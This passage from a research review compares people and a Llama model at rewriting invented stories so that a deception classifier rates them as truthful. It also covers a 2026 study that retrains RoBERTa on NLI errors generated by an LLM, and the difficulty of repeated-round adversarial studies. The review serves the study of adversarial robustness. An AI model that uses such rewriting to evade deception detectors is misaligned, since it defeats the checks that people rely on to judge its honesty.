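(AUC is the probability that the classifier rates a random true story as more truthful than a random invented one, so 0.5 is chance. The percentages count success within ten attempts and are not comparable with fooling rates per example.)

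People did about equally well in both directions, while Llama succeeded in only one. Some of Llama's success required no adversarial skill. When the researchers asked it only to paraphrase, without mentioning deception, a single rewrite flipped 35.4% of the invented stories, compared with 53.8% for its first attempt under the adversarial instructions. A training set built from Llama's successes would contain almost entirely one kind of error. These results come from one model with one set of instructions, though, and the strongest models of late 2026 might do better.

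Human successes were expensive by comparison. The 330 people earned £9 an hour and took a median of 26 minutes, for a total cost of roughly £1,300. They produced about 117 valid successes, at £11 each.

Pfründer and colleagues never retrained the classifier, so their results cover attacks on a fixed target. Llama made similar changes to the stories regardless of the target label, and a classifier might learn to discount those changes after being retrained once. People varied their changes depending on the label, so their rewrites might keep fooling the classifier for longer. Testing this would take at least a second round of attacks, against a retrained classifier.

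### Repeated rounds since 2025

Recent work that retrains the target model tends to use no human writers. In *Learning What to Fail On*, Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2026) have a Llama model write NLI hypotheses and keep only those that a small RoBERTa model gets wrong. Three other language models must also all agree with the intended label. About a fifth of roughly 30,000 candidates passed both tests. A program groups these errors by type, learns from validation scores which types are worth training on, and retrains RoBERTa before the next round.

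Accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.6% on SNLI, from 75.0% to 81.0% on *Adversarial NLI* and from 54.7% to 72.0% on MultiNLI. Without the check by the three judges, the scores still reached 91.7%, 78.9% and 70.0%, so most of the improvement came from the generated examples themselves. The starting score on *Adversarial NLI* is hard to reconcile with earlier results, in which a larger RoBERTa with more training data, but no adversarial examples, scored between 22% and 54% on the benchmark's three rounds. The test sets may therefore differ, which makes the gains easier to trust than the absolute scores. Kazoom and colleagues also have no human-written data from the same rounds for comparison, so the experiment can't show whether people would have found errors that the Llama model missed.

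No known study from 2025 or 2026 compares static, dynamic and standard groups of people writing against a large language model over repeated rounds. *IH-Challenge* used human adversaries and made a before-and-after comparison, but the models stayed fixed while people attacked them.

Low fooling rates would make such a study hard to run. Wallace and colleagues collected about 550 examples per group in each round. At a success rate of 0.4%, as in *IH-Challenge*, that would yield about two model errors per round, too few to correct much in an update or to measure whether the rate had changed. Researchers would need far more writing per round, more skilled writers, or a task on which current models still fail often. Romero Diaz and colleagues suggest tasks with free-text answers, where writers do not have to build every question around one stretch of a passage.
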